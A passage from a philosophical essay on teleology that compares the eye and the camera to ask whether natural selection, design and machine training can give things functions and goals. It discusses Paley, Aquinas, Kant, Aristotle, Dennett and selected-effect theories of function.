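# Natural selection, design, and the ascription of goals to artifacts and trained machines

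## Means, ends, selection and design

Teleology is the study of what things are for, what they aim at, and whether either can explain why they are as they are. Its standard puzzle starts from the similarity between an eye and a camera. Both have an opening that admits light, a lens that bends it, and a surface at the back on which an image forms. Engineers made the camera because they wanted pictures, whereas nobody made the eye, which arose by natural selection. Philosophers and biologists disagree about how much that difference matters, and especially about whether anything can be a means to an end that no mind intended. The question now arises for trained machines too, because people choose what such a machine should achieve but do not work out how it will achieve it.

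### What it is for a part to suit an end

A lens suits the end of forming a sharp image because its curvature, transparency and distance from the surface behind it all fit the way light bends. A lens that is too flat, cloudy or in the wrong place does not form a sharp image. The English clergyman William Paley gave the classic description of this kind of fit in *Natural Theology* (1802). Paley imagines finding a watch on a heath and observes that it would not tell the time if its parts had a different shape, size or order. He then compares the eye with the telescope and with the camera obscura, a darkened chamber that was the forerunner of the modern camera. He also notes that light entering the eye from water needs a more convex surface to bend it than light entering from air, and that the lens in a fish's eye is much rounder than a land animal's.

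Means-ends fit is the suitability of a structure or behaviour for bringing about some outcome, beyond what chance would explain. A stone that holds a door open shows little fit, because almost any heavy object would do the same, but the eye shows a great deal, because hardly any arrangement of jelly, muscle and nerve would form an image. Fit comes in degrees, and someone who knows optics can establish that the eye has it without knowing how the eye originated. Paley also inferred that the eye, like a watch, had a maker who "comprehended its construction, and designed its use". That inference needs the premise that nothing else could produce so close a fit.

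### Selection and design

Natural selection requires that organisms vary, that their offspring inherit some of the variations, and that some variants leave more offspring than others because of what the variations do. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* adds a condition that the biologist John Maynard Smith stressed, which is that organisms must multiply and not merely replace themselves, since selection requires a surplus of offspring. New variations come from mutations, which are changes in the hereditary material. Mutations are random only in the sense that their occurrence does not depend on what the organism needs.

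Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, uses a culture of gut bacteria to explain how a process that depends on chance mutations can produce something as improbable as an eye. The bacteria are initially sensitive to the antibiotic streptomycin and cannot grow without the amino acid histidine. About one cell in a hundred million mutates to resistance, so a culture of two to three billion contains twenty or thirty resistant cells. When streptomycin is added, only those survive, and within hours their descendants number billions. The descendants are then moved to a plate that has streptomycin but no histidine. About four in a hundred million have mutated so that they can grow without histidine, and roughly a hundred cells start colonies. Two rounds of selection thus make cells with both mutations common, although the chance of both occurring together in one cell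 is 4 in 10^16, too small to count on even in a large laboratory culture.

The eye took many more rounds of selection. Nilsson (2009), in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, identifies four successive innovations: efficient light-sensitive pigments, a dark screening pigment that lets an animal tell where light comes from, folding of the light-sensitive membranes, and focusing optics. A smaller opening gives a sharper image but lets in less light, and in the computer simulation of *What if eye...?* creatures with pinhole eyes stopped improving for this reason. A lens avoids the trade-off by giving a sharp image through a wide opening. Each of the earlier, simpler eyes spread because of what it already did for the animals that had it, not because it might lead to a lens.

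A designer starts with an outcome in mind. Someone who wants a lasting picture of a scene knows or guesses that a glass lens will project one onto a plate, works out how far apart the lens and plate must be, then draws and builds a box to hold them. The plan may be poor and the first box may leak light, but the maker had the picture in mind before any camera existed. Biologists often borrow the vocabulary of design. In *Adaptation*, Lewontin (1978) describes the modern view as holding that the external world sets "problems" for organisms to "solve", and the quotation marks are his. A camera maker has a problem in mind, but the squid's ancestors simply saw better than their neighbours.

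In *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin is wary of comparing the eye to a telescope. He grants that the comparison is almost impossible to avoid, but the best human intellects perfected the telescope over a long time, and he asks whether it is presumptuous to infer that a similar process formed the eye.

### Training

Engineers now have another way to obtain a fit between means and end. Many recent cameras contain a program that finds a person's eye in the scene, so that the lens can focus on it. Writing rules by hand that pick out eyes of every colour, in every light and at every angle, is very hard. So engineers set up a network, a long calculation containing perhaps millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and begin with random values. They collect photographs on which people have marked the eyes. The network produces a guess for each photograph, a formula turns the gap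 between guess and mark into a number, the error, and an automatic procedure changes every parameter slightly in the direction that most reduces the error. Then the cycle repeats, often millions of times. The usual procedure of this kind is gradient descent, and for each parameter w it amounts to

new w = old w − (step size) × (slope of the error with respect to w).

A toy machine that multiplies its input by a single parameter, w, shows the arithmetic. Suppose w starts at 1 and the right answer for the input 2 is 6. The machine gives 2, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16, so raising w will lower the error. With a step size of 0.05, w rises to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the error falls to 5.76. Another step takes w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. After a couple of dozen steps w is very close to 3, although nobody set it to that value.

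Training in which every example comes with its right answer, as here, is called supervised learning. Reinforcement learning has no right answers to copy. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that it earns more reward over a run of actions. *An ocular biomechanics environment for reinforcement learning* (2020) applies the method to a simulated eye. Six muscles turn the eyeball, and a glance to one side requires some of them to pull while their opposites slacken. To train a controller by supervised learning, a researcher would need a record of the correct muscle activations at every moment. Reinforcement learning needs only a score, such as one that increases the nearer the gaze lands to its target. However, a score does not show which of many actions earned it, and the paper describes the method as fundamentally more difficult than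 supervised learning.

### Function, purpose, goal and desire

An item's function is what it is for, as opposed to everything it happens to do. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, last revised in 2026) gives two tests that most theories of biological function try to pass. A theory should exclude lucky usefulness, such as the nose's usefulness for holding up glasses, and it should allow for malfunction, so that a heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Philosophers dispute what gives an item its function. One leading answer is that the function is the effect for which selection kept earlier items of the same type.

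A goal is an outcome towards which a whole system directs its behaviour, so a heart has no goal. Okasha (2022) remarks in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that one can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is. The parts of a thermostat also have functions, such as the metal strip that Tugby describes in *Teleology*, whose function is to gauge temperature. The whole device switches the heating on and off to return the room to twenty degrees after someone opens a window, so in a modest sense twenty degrees is its goal. A purpose is the end that somebody has in making, using or doing something. The thermostat's purpose can therefore change without any change in the device, for example from its owner's comfort this winter to the safety of the pipes next winter.

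A dog fetching a stick goes round the fence when it cannot go through, and searches the long grass where the stick fell. The dog's goal is the stick, or getting hold of it, and most people would add that the dog wants it. Wanting is a state of mind that can exist without the behaviour, so a dog on a lead may want the stick without going after it. A person saving for a house also has a goal and wants it, but she can say what the money is for, weigh the house against a holiday, and keep saving even on a day when her strongest desire is to spend the money.

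A behaviour's goal can also differ from its function. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. They move in response to light, and an experimenter with a lamp can show that they keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright therefore called constant light the goal. The function would be the benefit that explains the behaviour, which is probably something associated with light, such as escape from predators.

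### Teleology and teleonomy

The word "teleology" comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, separate two uses of it. It can mean a form of explanation, such as saying that the lens is there to focus light, or the thing that needs explaining, the apparent direction of living things towards ends. They also contrast Plato, who placed the ends of nature in the mind of a divine craftsman, with Aristotle, who placed them in the organisms themselves, without a craftsman. Paley's view is closer to Plato's.

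By the twentieth century many biologists avoided the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the biologist Ernst Mayr thought that talk of ends suggested a special life force, causes that lie in the future, a conflict with mechanical explanation, and minds where there are none. The worry about future causes is the easiest to answer. If an eye exists in order to see, it would seem that a later act of seeing must cause the earlier eye. Tugby replies that a knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything, in which case there is no future cut that could be a cause.

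The biologist Colin Pittendrigh complained that his colleagues were too scrupulous about mentioning purpose. They would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. In 1958 he proposed calling end-directed systems "teleonomic", so that biologists could describe them without "a commitment to Aristotelian teleology as an efficient causal principle". An efficient cause is one that brings something about, and the phrase misrepresents Aristotle, who distinguished ends from efficient causes. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, found that the psychologist Floyd Allport had already used the word in 1937 for descriptions of what a person seems to be trying to do, as opposed to hidden traits that make the person do it.

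The term "teleonomy" was most popular in the 1960s and 1970s and later took on too many meanings. Mayr restricted it to processes controlled by a genetic program, while others used it for the whole study of adaptation or for the basic project of any living thing. Dresow and Love conclude that biologists can do without it, since philosophers have shown that explanation by selection is already a legitimate kind of teleological explanation. They are probably right about the word, but the distinction Hennig finds behind it is still useful, because a biologist has to notice that eyes suit seeing before asking how they came to suit it. In that sense, teleonomy is end-directedness described without yet claiming that the end caused anything or that a mind intended it.

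### Four things that "differs in kind" could mean

Origin is a poor guide to how eyes and cameras differ as products, which may be what someone means by saying that they differ in kind. Squid and octopuses have a camera-type eye with a lens, as vertebrates do, but *Transcriptome Analysis of Nautilus and Pygmy Squid Developing Eye* describes how their relative the *Nautilus* has a pinhole eye with no lens or cornea. The eye of a *Nautilus* is therefore optically closer to a pinhole camera than to the eye of a squid.

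Design and natural selection differ more clearly as processes, since a designer represents the outcome and natural selection involves no representation of it. Ayala expresses this difference by calling the end-directedness of organisms "internal" and that of tools "external". Yet he puts the eye, the hand, the watch and the faucet in one class when he sorts things by how their structure relates to their end, so different processes can produce things that are alike in this respect.

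A third claim concerns the standards of success that the processes create. Makers and users set the standard for an artifact and can change it. Blur is normally a fault in a camera, for example, but not to photographers who buy lenses for their soft blur. No one's decision makes a cataract a defect, so if it is one, the standard must come from somewhere else. Not everyone thinks such a standard exists. The philosopher Robert Cummins gave up the idea of malfunction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view is that a heart that cannot keep up the circulation because it has a large hole simply lacks that function.

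Finally, the explanations may differ in whether they require past success. A camera has a lens because someone believed it would focus light. That explanation would hold for the very first camera, even if the belief had been false and the lens had never worked. An eye has a lens because earlier lenses did focus light and the animals that had them left more young. Both explanations have the form "it is there because of what it does", but it is open to argument whether that makes them one kind of explanation or two.

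Accepting any one of these claims does not settle the others. Two people can agree about how eyes arose and still disagree about whether a blind eye falls short of some standard. A philosopher who, like Immanuel Kant, thinks every end depends on a concept of that end will infer far more from the difference between selection and design than one who does not.

### Why trained machines make the question pressing

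The program that finds eyes in the camera's view falls between the camera, which was designed, and the eye, which evolved by natural selection. Engineers chose the end it serves, gathered the photographs and wrote the formula for the error, much as a designer would. But Paley's watchmaker understood how the watch was constructed, whereas nobody plans the inner workings of a trained network in advance. The parameters have their values because small changes reduced the error. A microbiologist who adds streptomycin to a culture similarly decides what will count as success but not how a cell will achieve it. The parallel is loose because training usually alters a single network repeatedly, without producing offspring.

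Suppose part of the network turns out to respond to small dark discs. If an item's function must come from a designer's intention, detecting pupils is not this part's function, because no engineer intended it to be there. If a history of success is enough, perhaps it is, provided that adjustment to reduce error counts as the right sort of history. The goal of the simulated eye's controller, if it has one, is similarly unclear. Researchers rewarded the controller for bringing the gaze onto a target. Its goal might be to reach the target or to gain the reward, or it might have no goal at all. Its behaviour may look the same in every case, as long as reaching the target is what earns the reward.

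## The argument that an end requires a concept in some mind

Many philosophers have held that nothing can be a means to an end unless some mind has conceived the end. They start from everyday actions, such as pressing a button on a remote control so that a match will come on. The match comes on after the press, so it cannot have caused the press. The viewer's expectation of the match and wish to see it caused the press. Teufel (2025), in *Kant and Teleology*, uses this example to introduce what he calls the teleological loop, in which a thing exists for the sake of its effect, so the effect seems to be a cause of the thing. The loop is harmless in human action because a person can anticipate an effect before anything has produced it, and these philosophers add that only a mind can do this.

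1. A thing is a means to an end only if it exists, or is the way it is, because of that end.
2. An outcome that lies in the future, or that never comes about, can be a cause only if something represents it beforehand.
3. Representing an outcome as an end takes a concept of it.
4. So a thing that suits an outcome has that outcome as its end only if some mind had a concept of the outcome. Otherwise its purpose is only apparent.

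Premise 2 mentions outcomes that never occur because plans fail. Someone who digs a well in dry ground is looking for water, but there is no water there to cause the digging. In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru regards causation by what does not exist as a worse problem than the familiar problem of future causes.

A dog that smells buried meat represents the meat in some way. Under premise 3, the meat is an end for the dog only if the dog also thinks of it under a general concept, as something to obtain, and thinks of digging as a way to obtain it. Without premise 3, much animal behaviour would have ends, though the lens of an eye still would not.

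The argument concludes that if a thing has an end, some mind conceived that end. Philosophers have used this claim to reach conflicting conclusions. Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, was sure that natural things have ends and inferred a mind behind nature. Weigel (2024) reports in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas’s Fifth Way* that William Ockham, in the fourteenth century, thought final causes had no place in the workings of things that lack intelligence. Immanuel Kant thought we could not know whether there is a mind behind nature, and therefore could not know whether organisms have ends.

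### Aquinas's archer

The Fifth Way is the last of five arguments for the existence of God in Aquinas's *Summa theologiae*. Aquinas says that natural bodies lack intelligence, yet always or usually act in the same way to obtain what is best. He infers that they reach their ends by a tendency and not by chance. But he holds that a thing without intelligence tends to an end only if something with knowledge and intelligence directs it, "as an arrow is directed by an archer". He concludes that some intelligent being directs all natural things to their ends, and that we call this being God.

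Weigel points out that the Fifth Way gives no support for the premise about the archer, but Aquinas argues for it elsewhere. He says that an agent would not do one thing rather than another unless something determined it to a particular effect. The will does this in a rational agent, and a natural inclination does it in everything else, which is why oaks produce acorns and not apples. Aquinas adds that things without reason "do not know the nature of an end as such" and so cannot direct anything towards one. This is very nearly premise 3, and without it a philosopher could say that the oak simply has acorns as its end. Aquinas allows that animals have a basic awareness of things, but a swallow does not grasp the nest as an end and building it as the means, so someone else must have done so.

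The arrow is a slightly misleading example because it gets its direction from outside and would otherwise lie still, whereas Aquinas thinks the swallow's tendency to build belongs to its own nature. A thermostat is a closer comparison. Its tendency to bring the room back to twenty degrees lies in its own parts, but somebody chose those parts.

Aquinas also thinks that good results need a special explanation. Heat breaks things down, he observes, but this helps only if it happens up to a certain point and in a certain way. He argues that if heat and similar causes were the only ones in nature, all the harmony and usefulness of things would be due to chance. He is right that chance alone is a hopeless explanation of an eye, but his argument considers only chance and intelligence. Ayala's bacteria show that selection is another possibility, since chance produced the mutations but did not make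 the mutants common. An experimenter supplied the streptomycin in that case, but soil microbes also make it, and resistance can spread in soil without an experimenter.

### Kant's definition of an end

In section 10 of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant defines an end as the object of a concept, insofar as we regard the concept as the cause of the object. A table is an end in this sense if a carpenter made it by following a concept of a table. Section 77 similarly defines an end, or purpose, as the product of a cause that acts on the basis of a representation of that product.

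The definition rests on an argument about the order of time. An owner builds a house for the rent it will bring in. The rent comes after the house, so it cannot have caused the construction, but the owner's idea of the rent came first and could have caused it. Kant concludes that there are only two kinds of causal connection, one between real things and one that goes through ideas, and that an effect can help cause its own cause only as an idea.

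Kreines (2005), in *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck*, defends this argument against the common view that modern biology has made it obsolete. A *Naturzweck*, or natural end, would be both a product of nature and an end. On Kreines's reconstruction, Kant assumes that real causes come before their effects, that the parts of a true end are present because of what they do in the whole, and that these conditions concern a single whole and its own parts, not a line of ancestors. For example, blood circulates because the heart pumps it, so a body has no circulation before it has a heart, and circulation cannot explain how the heart came to be there. Within that one body, only a prior concept of circulation could explain the heart's presence.

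Kant supports premise 1 with cases in which one thing merely benefits another. In one, a sea withdraws from its shore and leaves sandy soil in which pines flourish. Ordinary causes fully explain the sea's retreat, whether or not pines had ever grown there. If benefit alone made one thing happen or exist for the sake of another, the sea would have withdrawn for the sake of the pines, and whatever allows people to survive in the Arctic would be there for their sake, although, as Kant remarks, "one does not see why human beings have to live there at all".

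Kreines adds an argument from malfunction, using another of Kant's examples. Someone who finds a regular hexagon in the sand of an apparently uninhabited country cannot help thinking that a person drew it. If the hexagon actually formed by chance, and its sides were very slightly unequal, it would still look like a good attempt at a regular hexagon. But no side would really be too long, because there was nothing it was supposed to match. So if a heart that cannot pump is defective, and not merely disappointing to an observer, its connection with pumping must be more than an appearance. This is a good argument for premise 1 because it ties the standard to how the thing came about, but it does not show that a concept must have been involved.

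### Judging organisms as if somebody had intended them

Kant ties ends to concepts, but unlike Aquinas he does not go on to argue that organisms have an intelligent maker. In section 75 of the *Critique*, he asserts that human beings, with the minds they have, can make sense of certain natural things only by thinking of a cause that acts on intentions. He distinguishes this from the claim that those things could arise only from such a cause, which he does not assert.

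Kant describes the difference as one between determining and reflecting judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology* explains that determining judgment brings a thing under a concept one already has, while reflecting judgment looks for a concept to fit the thing. Judgments about purposes in nature are reflecting judgments. Kant says that we do not observe intentions in organisms but "merely add this concept to nature's products in our thought" as a guide.

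In section 77, Kant tries to explain why human beings cannot do without the guide. Our understanding works from parts to wholes, so we can regard a real whole in nature only as the joint effect of its parts and their forces. In an organism, the parts also seem to depend on the whole. A whole cannot produce the parts that compose it, so we can picture this dependence only by supposing that an idea of the whole came first and determined what the parts would be. Kant then describes a different kind of understanding, which would begin with the whole and proceed to the parts. It might see how an organism is possible without thinking of an intention. Kant does not say that such an understanding exists, but if the idea of it involves no contradiction, our need to think of an intention may be a fact about us and not about organisms.

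In his best-known remark on biology, Kant says it is absurd to hope for another Newton who will explain the production of even a blade of grass by natural laws that no intention has ordered. But he adds that it would be presumptuous to rule out a hidden mechanism in nature sufficient to produce one. Nor, in his view, can we infer from a blade of grass that God exists. We can say only that we cannot conceive how it is possible without thinking of an intelligent cause.

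Kant's remark about Newton was wrong, or at least much too confident, in denying that we could grasp how well-fitted organisms arise without intention. Darwin published an account of how they can some seventy years later, and people with ordinary minds understand it. The caution that follows the remark has held up better, because it left room for such a mechanism in nature.

### What the doctrine allows a biologist to say

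Kant wants biologists to keep asking what organs are for. One of his maxims is that nothing in an organism is in vain. An anatomist who follows it and finds a small muscle attached to the lens of a fish's eye will ask what the muscle contributes to seeing, and may discover that it moves the lens. Interpreters disagree about what the anatomist is then entitled to say.

Kreines gives the strictest answer. To say that the muscle is there for the sake of focusing is to explain its presence by that benefit, and Kant thinks we can never justify such an explanation. The judgment is still useful, because without it someone might say that grass just has a natural power to grow and inquire no further. Looking for the use of each part leads to smaller parts and finally, if all goes well, to a mechanical explanation without purposes. Many other commentators read Kant as requiring only that an organism's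 parts *seem* to be there for the whole. Kreines objects that we could easily know whether things seem that way, so Kant would have had no reason to restrict the judgment to an "as if". Baum, in *Kant on Teleological Thinking and Its Failures*, likewise holds that natural ends are valid only for those who judge, and calls the concept at least paradoxical, since an organism would have to be an end and yet, unlike a watch, have no maker outside it.

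Breitenbach, in *Biological Purposiveness and Analogical Reflection*, agrees that purposes guide research, but argues that they also make it possible to see something as alive in the first place. On her reading, we do this by analogy with our own reason rather than with artifacts. People set themselves ends and organise their activities to pursue them, and a tree whose leaves, branches and roots maintain one another looks as if it were striving for its own survival. An artifact is a poor model because its organisation comes from somebody else. Breitenbach compares the judgment to finding something beautiful. We cannot check whether the tree is really striving, although a botanist can study the photosynthesis and cell division that the analogy picks out.

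Teufel takes the central notion to contain much less. He emphasises Kant's definition of purposiveness as "the causality of a concept with respect to its object" and takes it to concern a thing's origin. An object is purposive in this sense just when its concept was among its causes. What the object is for and whether it does that well are separate questions, which depend on experience and on people's wishes. On this reading, Kant's principle is that minds like ours must approach nature on the assumption that it contains an order we can grasp, and we can conceive of such an order only on the model of things made from concepts. Teufel thinks all our theoretical knowledge presupposes this principle. With some objects, we also experience it as a feeling that the object originated in a concept, whether or not it did.

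If purposes are only a guide to mechanisms, as Kreines holds, a complete mechanical account of the fish's eye would make them unnecessary, whereas they would remain if Breitenbach is right that they are part of seeing the fish as a living thing. Section 77 supports Breitenbach, since Kant says there that mechanical explanation could never replace teleological explanation, though Kreines can answer that Kant did not expect human beings to complete the mechanical account. None of these readings allows the anatomist to state, as a plain fact about the fish, that the muscle is for focusing. Most biologists would find this restriction too strict, so it matters whether the premises require it.

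### Ends without deliberation

Few people have tried to escape the argument by giving up premise 1, which says that an end must help to explain the thing that serves it. Robert Cummins gives up the corresponding claim about functions. On his account, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of a larger system that interests us, however the part got there. Kreines points out that, given the right interests, this account gives the sea a function in the growth of the pines, and gives our organs functions in our capacity to die of a disease. Anyone who wants to exclude these cases has a reason to keep premise 1 and look for a fault elsewhere in the argument.

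Aristotle rejected the idea that ends require thought. Chapter 8 of the second book of his *Physics* is, according to Weigel, a source of the Fifth Way, but Aristotle did not conclude that a mind directs nature. He says that spiders make webs and swallows make nests without art, inquiry or deliberation, and that plants grow leaves to shade their fruit and send their roots down for nourishment. He thinks it absurd to deny purpose because nobody can observe the agent deliberating, since even craft does not involve deliberation. He adds that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would produce ships by nature.

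Coope (2021), in *Aristotle on nature, deliberation, and purposiveness*, observes that the statement that craft does not deliberate is puzzling, because some crafts obviously involve deliberation. Perhaps the best case for it is a practised craftsman, such as a potter who no longer has to work out how to centre the clay. The example shows that one can act for an end without deliberating. A defender of premise 3 can accept this, because the potter still knows what a pot is.

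Aristotle's better argument is from regularity. He considers a theory, which he associates with Empedocles, that the parts of animals first came together by coincidence. On this theory, combinations that happened to be fittingly organised survived, and others, such as oxen with human faces, perished. Aristotle rejects it because teeth regularly come up in the right places, and results of chance are not regular. He thinks that whatever does not happen by chance or coincidence must happen for an end.

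Aristotle's dilemma has a gap similar to the one in Aquinas's, though Aristotle needs no intelligent director. Teeth come up regularly because animals inherit the way they develop. If selection among chance variations shaped what they inherit, we should expect this regularity, and it does not show that ends are a basic feature of nature. So Aristotle offers a real alternative to premise 3, but he does not explain how an end that nobody represents can have any effect. Some of his successors have simply accepted a special, non-mechanical kind of causality, which Teufel counts among the standard options. This allows spiders and trees to have ends, but it assumes the kind of causality that seemed mysterious in the first place.

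### Outcomes in the past

Darwin's theory challenges premise 2, the claim that a future or unrealised outcome can be a cause only if something represents it. The claim holds for any single outcome. The sharp image that a young hawk's eye will form tomorrow did not help build the eye. But the hawk has eyes partly because its ancestors' eyes formed such images, so past outcomes of the same type did help produce this eye. Capraru gives a similar explanation of hearts, on which an animal has its heart partly because its ancestors' hearts pumped blood.

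This also covers outcomes that never happen. Capraru borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, yet we explain why they exist by saying that they are there to fertilise eggs. The explanation works because earlier sperm did fertilise eggs. In the same way, a hawk that is blind from hatching has eyes because its ancestors' eyes could see. Neither explanation depends on a future or non-existent event. Kant's example could not show this possibility, because it involved a single house whose owner had the rent in mind.

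Kreines recognises selection as an alternative but thinks it has drawbacks. Selection explains types of trait over many generations, whereas Kant asks what could explain the parts of one organism. Treating the whole species as one large organism does not help, since its parts, too, must exist before they can have effects. Kant knew of theories in which species become better adapted over time, and he objected that they only "put off the explanation". Some present-day critics add that any notion of function meant to explain why a part is there will suggest design.

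The charge of postponement can be answered. The first patch of light-sensitive skin arose by mutation and happened to help its owner, so it was not there for the sake of anything. The patches that descended from it were there partly because it had helped, which left nothing for a concept to explain. This answer implies that the first useful patch, unlike the first camera, had no purpose, but that seems an acceptable concession.

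A defender of the argument may reply that none of this deserves the word "end", because nothing in the history of the hawk's eye aimed at seeing. One can use the word that way, but premise 2 was supposed to justify tying ends to minds, on the grounds that an outcome can explain the thing that brings it about only through a mind. Selection is another way for an outcome to do this, so the premise fails, and without it, restricting ends to minds is just a decision about how to use a word.

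### Termites and Gaudí

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that there were reasons for the design of an eye long before anyone could have had them in mind. He called such reasons free-floating rationales. Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, writes that Dennett meant to distinguish minds that merely act in accordance with reasons from minds that represent them.

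Dennett's favourite illustration pairs an Australian termite castle with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. The two look remarkably alike. Gaudí wrote manifestos, drew up plans and directed a team, whose members directed others in turn. The termites have no plan and nobody in charge, not even the queen. Each worker responds in inherited ways to what it meets nearby, and thousands of these responses produce a tower. Suppose that the tower's thick walls protect the colony. That is a reason for the walls to be thick, though no termite ever had it in mind. A biologist can discover this reason, but it was just as good a reason before there were biologists.

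Dennett calls this condition "competence without comprehension" and finds it in computers as well as in evolution. Before electronic machines, a computer was a person, often with a degree in mathematics, who had to understand arithmetic to do the job. Alan Turing showed that a machine could do the arithmetic without understanding it. In Dennett's view, Darwin likewise discovered that design could arise without understanding, and in both cases understanding turned out to be a late effect of the process rather than its source.

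Some cases lie between the termites and Gaudí. One is the fishing boats of Brittany, an example Dennett takes from the French philosopher Alain. Builders copy the boats that come back, so the sea determines which designs survive. The builders have the concept of a boat, and they may have theories about why a certain hull is good. The fishermen's intentions explain why there are boats at all, but if the builders' theories are wrong and the hull is good anyway, the fate of earlier boats explains its curve. The argument from concepts then has the awkward implication that the boat has a purpose while the curve of its hull only seems to have one.

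A follower of Kant will suspect that a free-floating rationale, a reason nobody has, is just a benefit by another name. The sea's withdrawal benefited the pines, yet there was no free-floating rationale for it. This objection would succeed if Dennett could appeal only to benefits, but the two cases also differ in their history. Thick walls spread among termites because of the protection they gave, whereas earlier help to pines did not cause the sea to withdraw. A free-floating rationale meets the demand of premise 1 if it includes this history, but is otherwise just a benefit.

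The word "reason" remains risky, since it suggests that somebody set a task. Dennett gives a similar warning in *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018). He says that when we work out how a creature functions, we tend to take the viewpoint of a designer who knows what has to be done, whereas evolution discovers means and ends at the same time. Sight was not a target before there were eyes. It is fairer to say that seeing gradually became the end of eyes, as its benefits began to explain why there were eyes, than to conclude, as Kantians may, that there was no end at all.

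### How comprehension could have arisen

Dennett still has to explain how creatures that understand their reasons came from creatures that do not. Clatterbuck examines the account in Dennett's book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), which arranges minds on four levels. Darwinian creatures have inborn responses. Skinnerian creatures learn by trial and error. Popperian creatures have an inner model on which they can try out an action before risking it. Gregorian creatures have many models and can think about which one to use. Dennett believes that only humans fully reach this last level and that they reached it through words. He also holds that we should not credit an animal with comprehension if competence is enough to explain its behaviour.

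Clatterbuck complains that the book says too little about the steps between levels. An animal that tests actions on an inner model has not yet acted, so it gets no feedback from the world. If it does not understand the model and has no little judge inside it, it is unclear what picks out the best result. The step to human understanding raises a chicken-and-egg problem. Hearing "hammer" in the right circumstances may draw a learner's attention to what such tools have in common, but only a learner who can already keep track of that feature will benefit. On one prominent view, the ability to represent abstract relations like this is what sets humans apart. If so, it had to exist before words could be of much use, and words cannot have produced it. An account of this step also needs to explain why dogs and bonobos that live among talking people get so little out of their words.

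In his reply Dennett admits that he "skimped" on the transitions and offers a sketch. He suggests that feelings may select actions in the simplest animals with inner models, because some anticipated actions come with a good or bad "smell". He mentions the Garcia effect, in which an animal learns in a single lesson to avoid something it associates with a smell. A rat that learns this way gets some of the advantage of an inner model without having much of one, and experimenters can easily fool it. Dennett also denies that speakers had to understand words before they could use them. He thinks understanding developed slowly as an effect of using words, and that cooperation and shared attention evolved along with it. Something in our ancestors' social life may explain why other species did not develop language.

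The suggestion about feelings is a reasonable answer to Clatterbuck's question about inner models, since a feeling can rank options without understanding them. The reply on language is weaker. It is plausible that use and understanding grew together, but Dennett does not say how the first speakers came to track the relations that their words marked, and his remark about social life begins with "maybe". None of this counts against his treatment of the termites, since there can be a reason for thick walls even if nobody ever explains how Gaudí came to have reasons of his own. The missing explanation matters more for a further argument about where minds come from.

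### If minds evolved too

In the argument from concepts, human purposes are the clear case, and the question is whether anything in nature resembles them. Capraru objects to this starting point. Many naturalists after Darwin took mental purpose for granted. They denied that there are purposes outside the minds of humans and similar animals, and explained apparent purposes elsewhere as projections of our own. But unless minds are outside nature, mental purpose needs a natural explanation too, and Capraru finds it attractive to derive mental purpose from a more general kind of purpose that organs also have.

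On this view, Kant's order of dependence is reversed. A camera maker can represent a picture that does not exist yet because her brain can represent absent things. She has such a brain partly because this capacity helped her ancestors find food, avoid danger or get on with one another. The house owner's idea of rent has a similar background. A concept that gives an artifact its end would then depend on a capacity that no concept produced, and makers' purposes would be a late, special case of something much older.

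If selection produced minds and no earlier mind arranged it, then conceiving ends cannot be the ultimate source of all fit between means and ends, because the ability to conceive ends is itself an example of such fit. A follower of Aquinas can still hold that God directs the whole process, including selection, but can no longer argue for this directly from the fact that eyes suit seeing.

Mental purpose could descend from biological purpose and still differ from it in kind, as mammals descend from fish without being a kind of fish. Concepts might have introduced something new, such as the ability to pursue an outcome that has never occurred in the history of the species. The first camera maker wanted a photograph, although nobody's ancestors had left more offspring by taking photographs. Selection can explain why people are able to form plans, but no photograph yet existed, so only a representation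 of a photograph could connect that outcome with the camera.

Breitenbach's reading of Kant suggests another objection, that we may understand purpose in nature only by comparison with our own. People knew what it was to want something long before they knew about selection, and perhaps nobody who had never pursued an end could understand what it means to say that an eye is for seeing. We would then have to understand purpose in minds before we could understand it in nature, even if mindless nature produced minds.

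The evolution of minds also does not answer Kreines's point about the hexagon. A blind hawk has eyes partly because earlier eyes saw, but it takes a further argument to show that this history makes blindness a failure rather than just another way for an eye to be.

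## Purposes that come from a history of selection

Whether a blind hawk's eyes are defective depends on whether they are for seeing. Most philosophers who think selection can settle what eyes are for build on a definition that Larry Wright published in 1973. According to Wright, the function of X is to do Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. By this definition, holding up glasses is not a function of noses, since it is not why noses are there. Wright meant the definition to cover artifacts as well as organs. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with reorienting the whole debate and regards much of the later literature as refining its idea.

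Wright's analysis needed refinement because of cases like one Christopher Boorse described in 1976. A scientist builds a laser and connects it by a rubber hose to a supply of chlorine gas. He notices a break in the hose, but before he can mend it he breathes in the gas and falls unconscious. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a result of the break, so the break meets both of Wright's conditions. Yet nobody would say that the break has the function of releasing gas.

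The break keeps itself in existence, but it does not descend from earlier breaks. Graham, in *Intelligent Design and Selective History*, gives a definition that requires descent. It uses the word "token" for an individual thing, such as this hawk's left eye, and "type" for the kind to which it belongs. A token t of type T has the function F if and only if:

1. t is a copy of earlier tokens of type T,
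2. those earlier tokens produced F, and
3. there was selection for T because they produced F.

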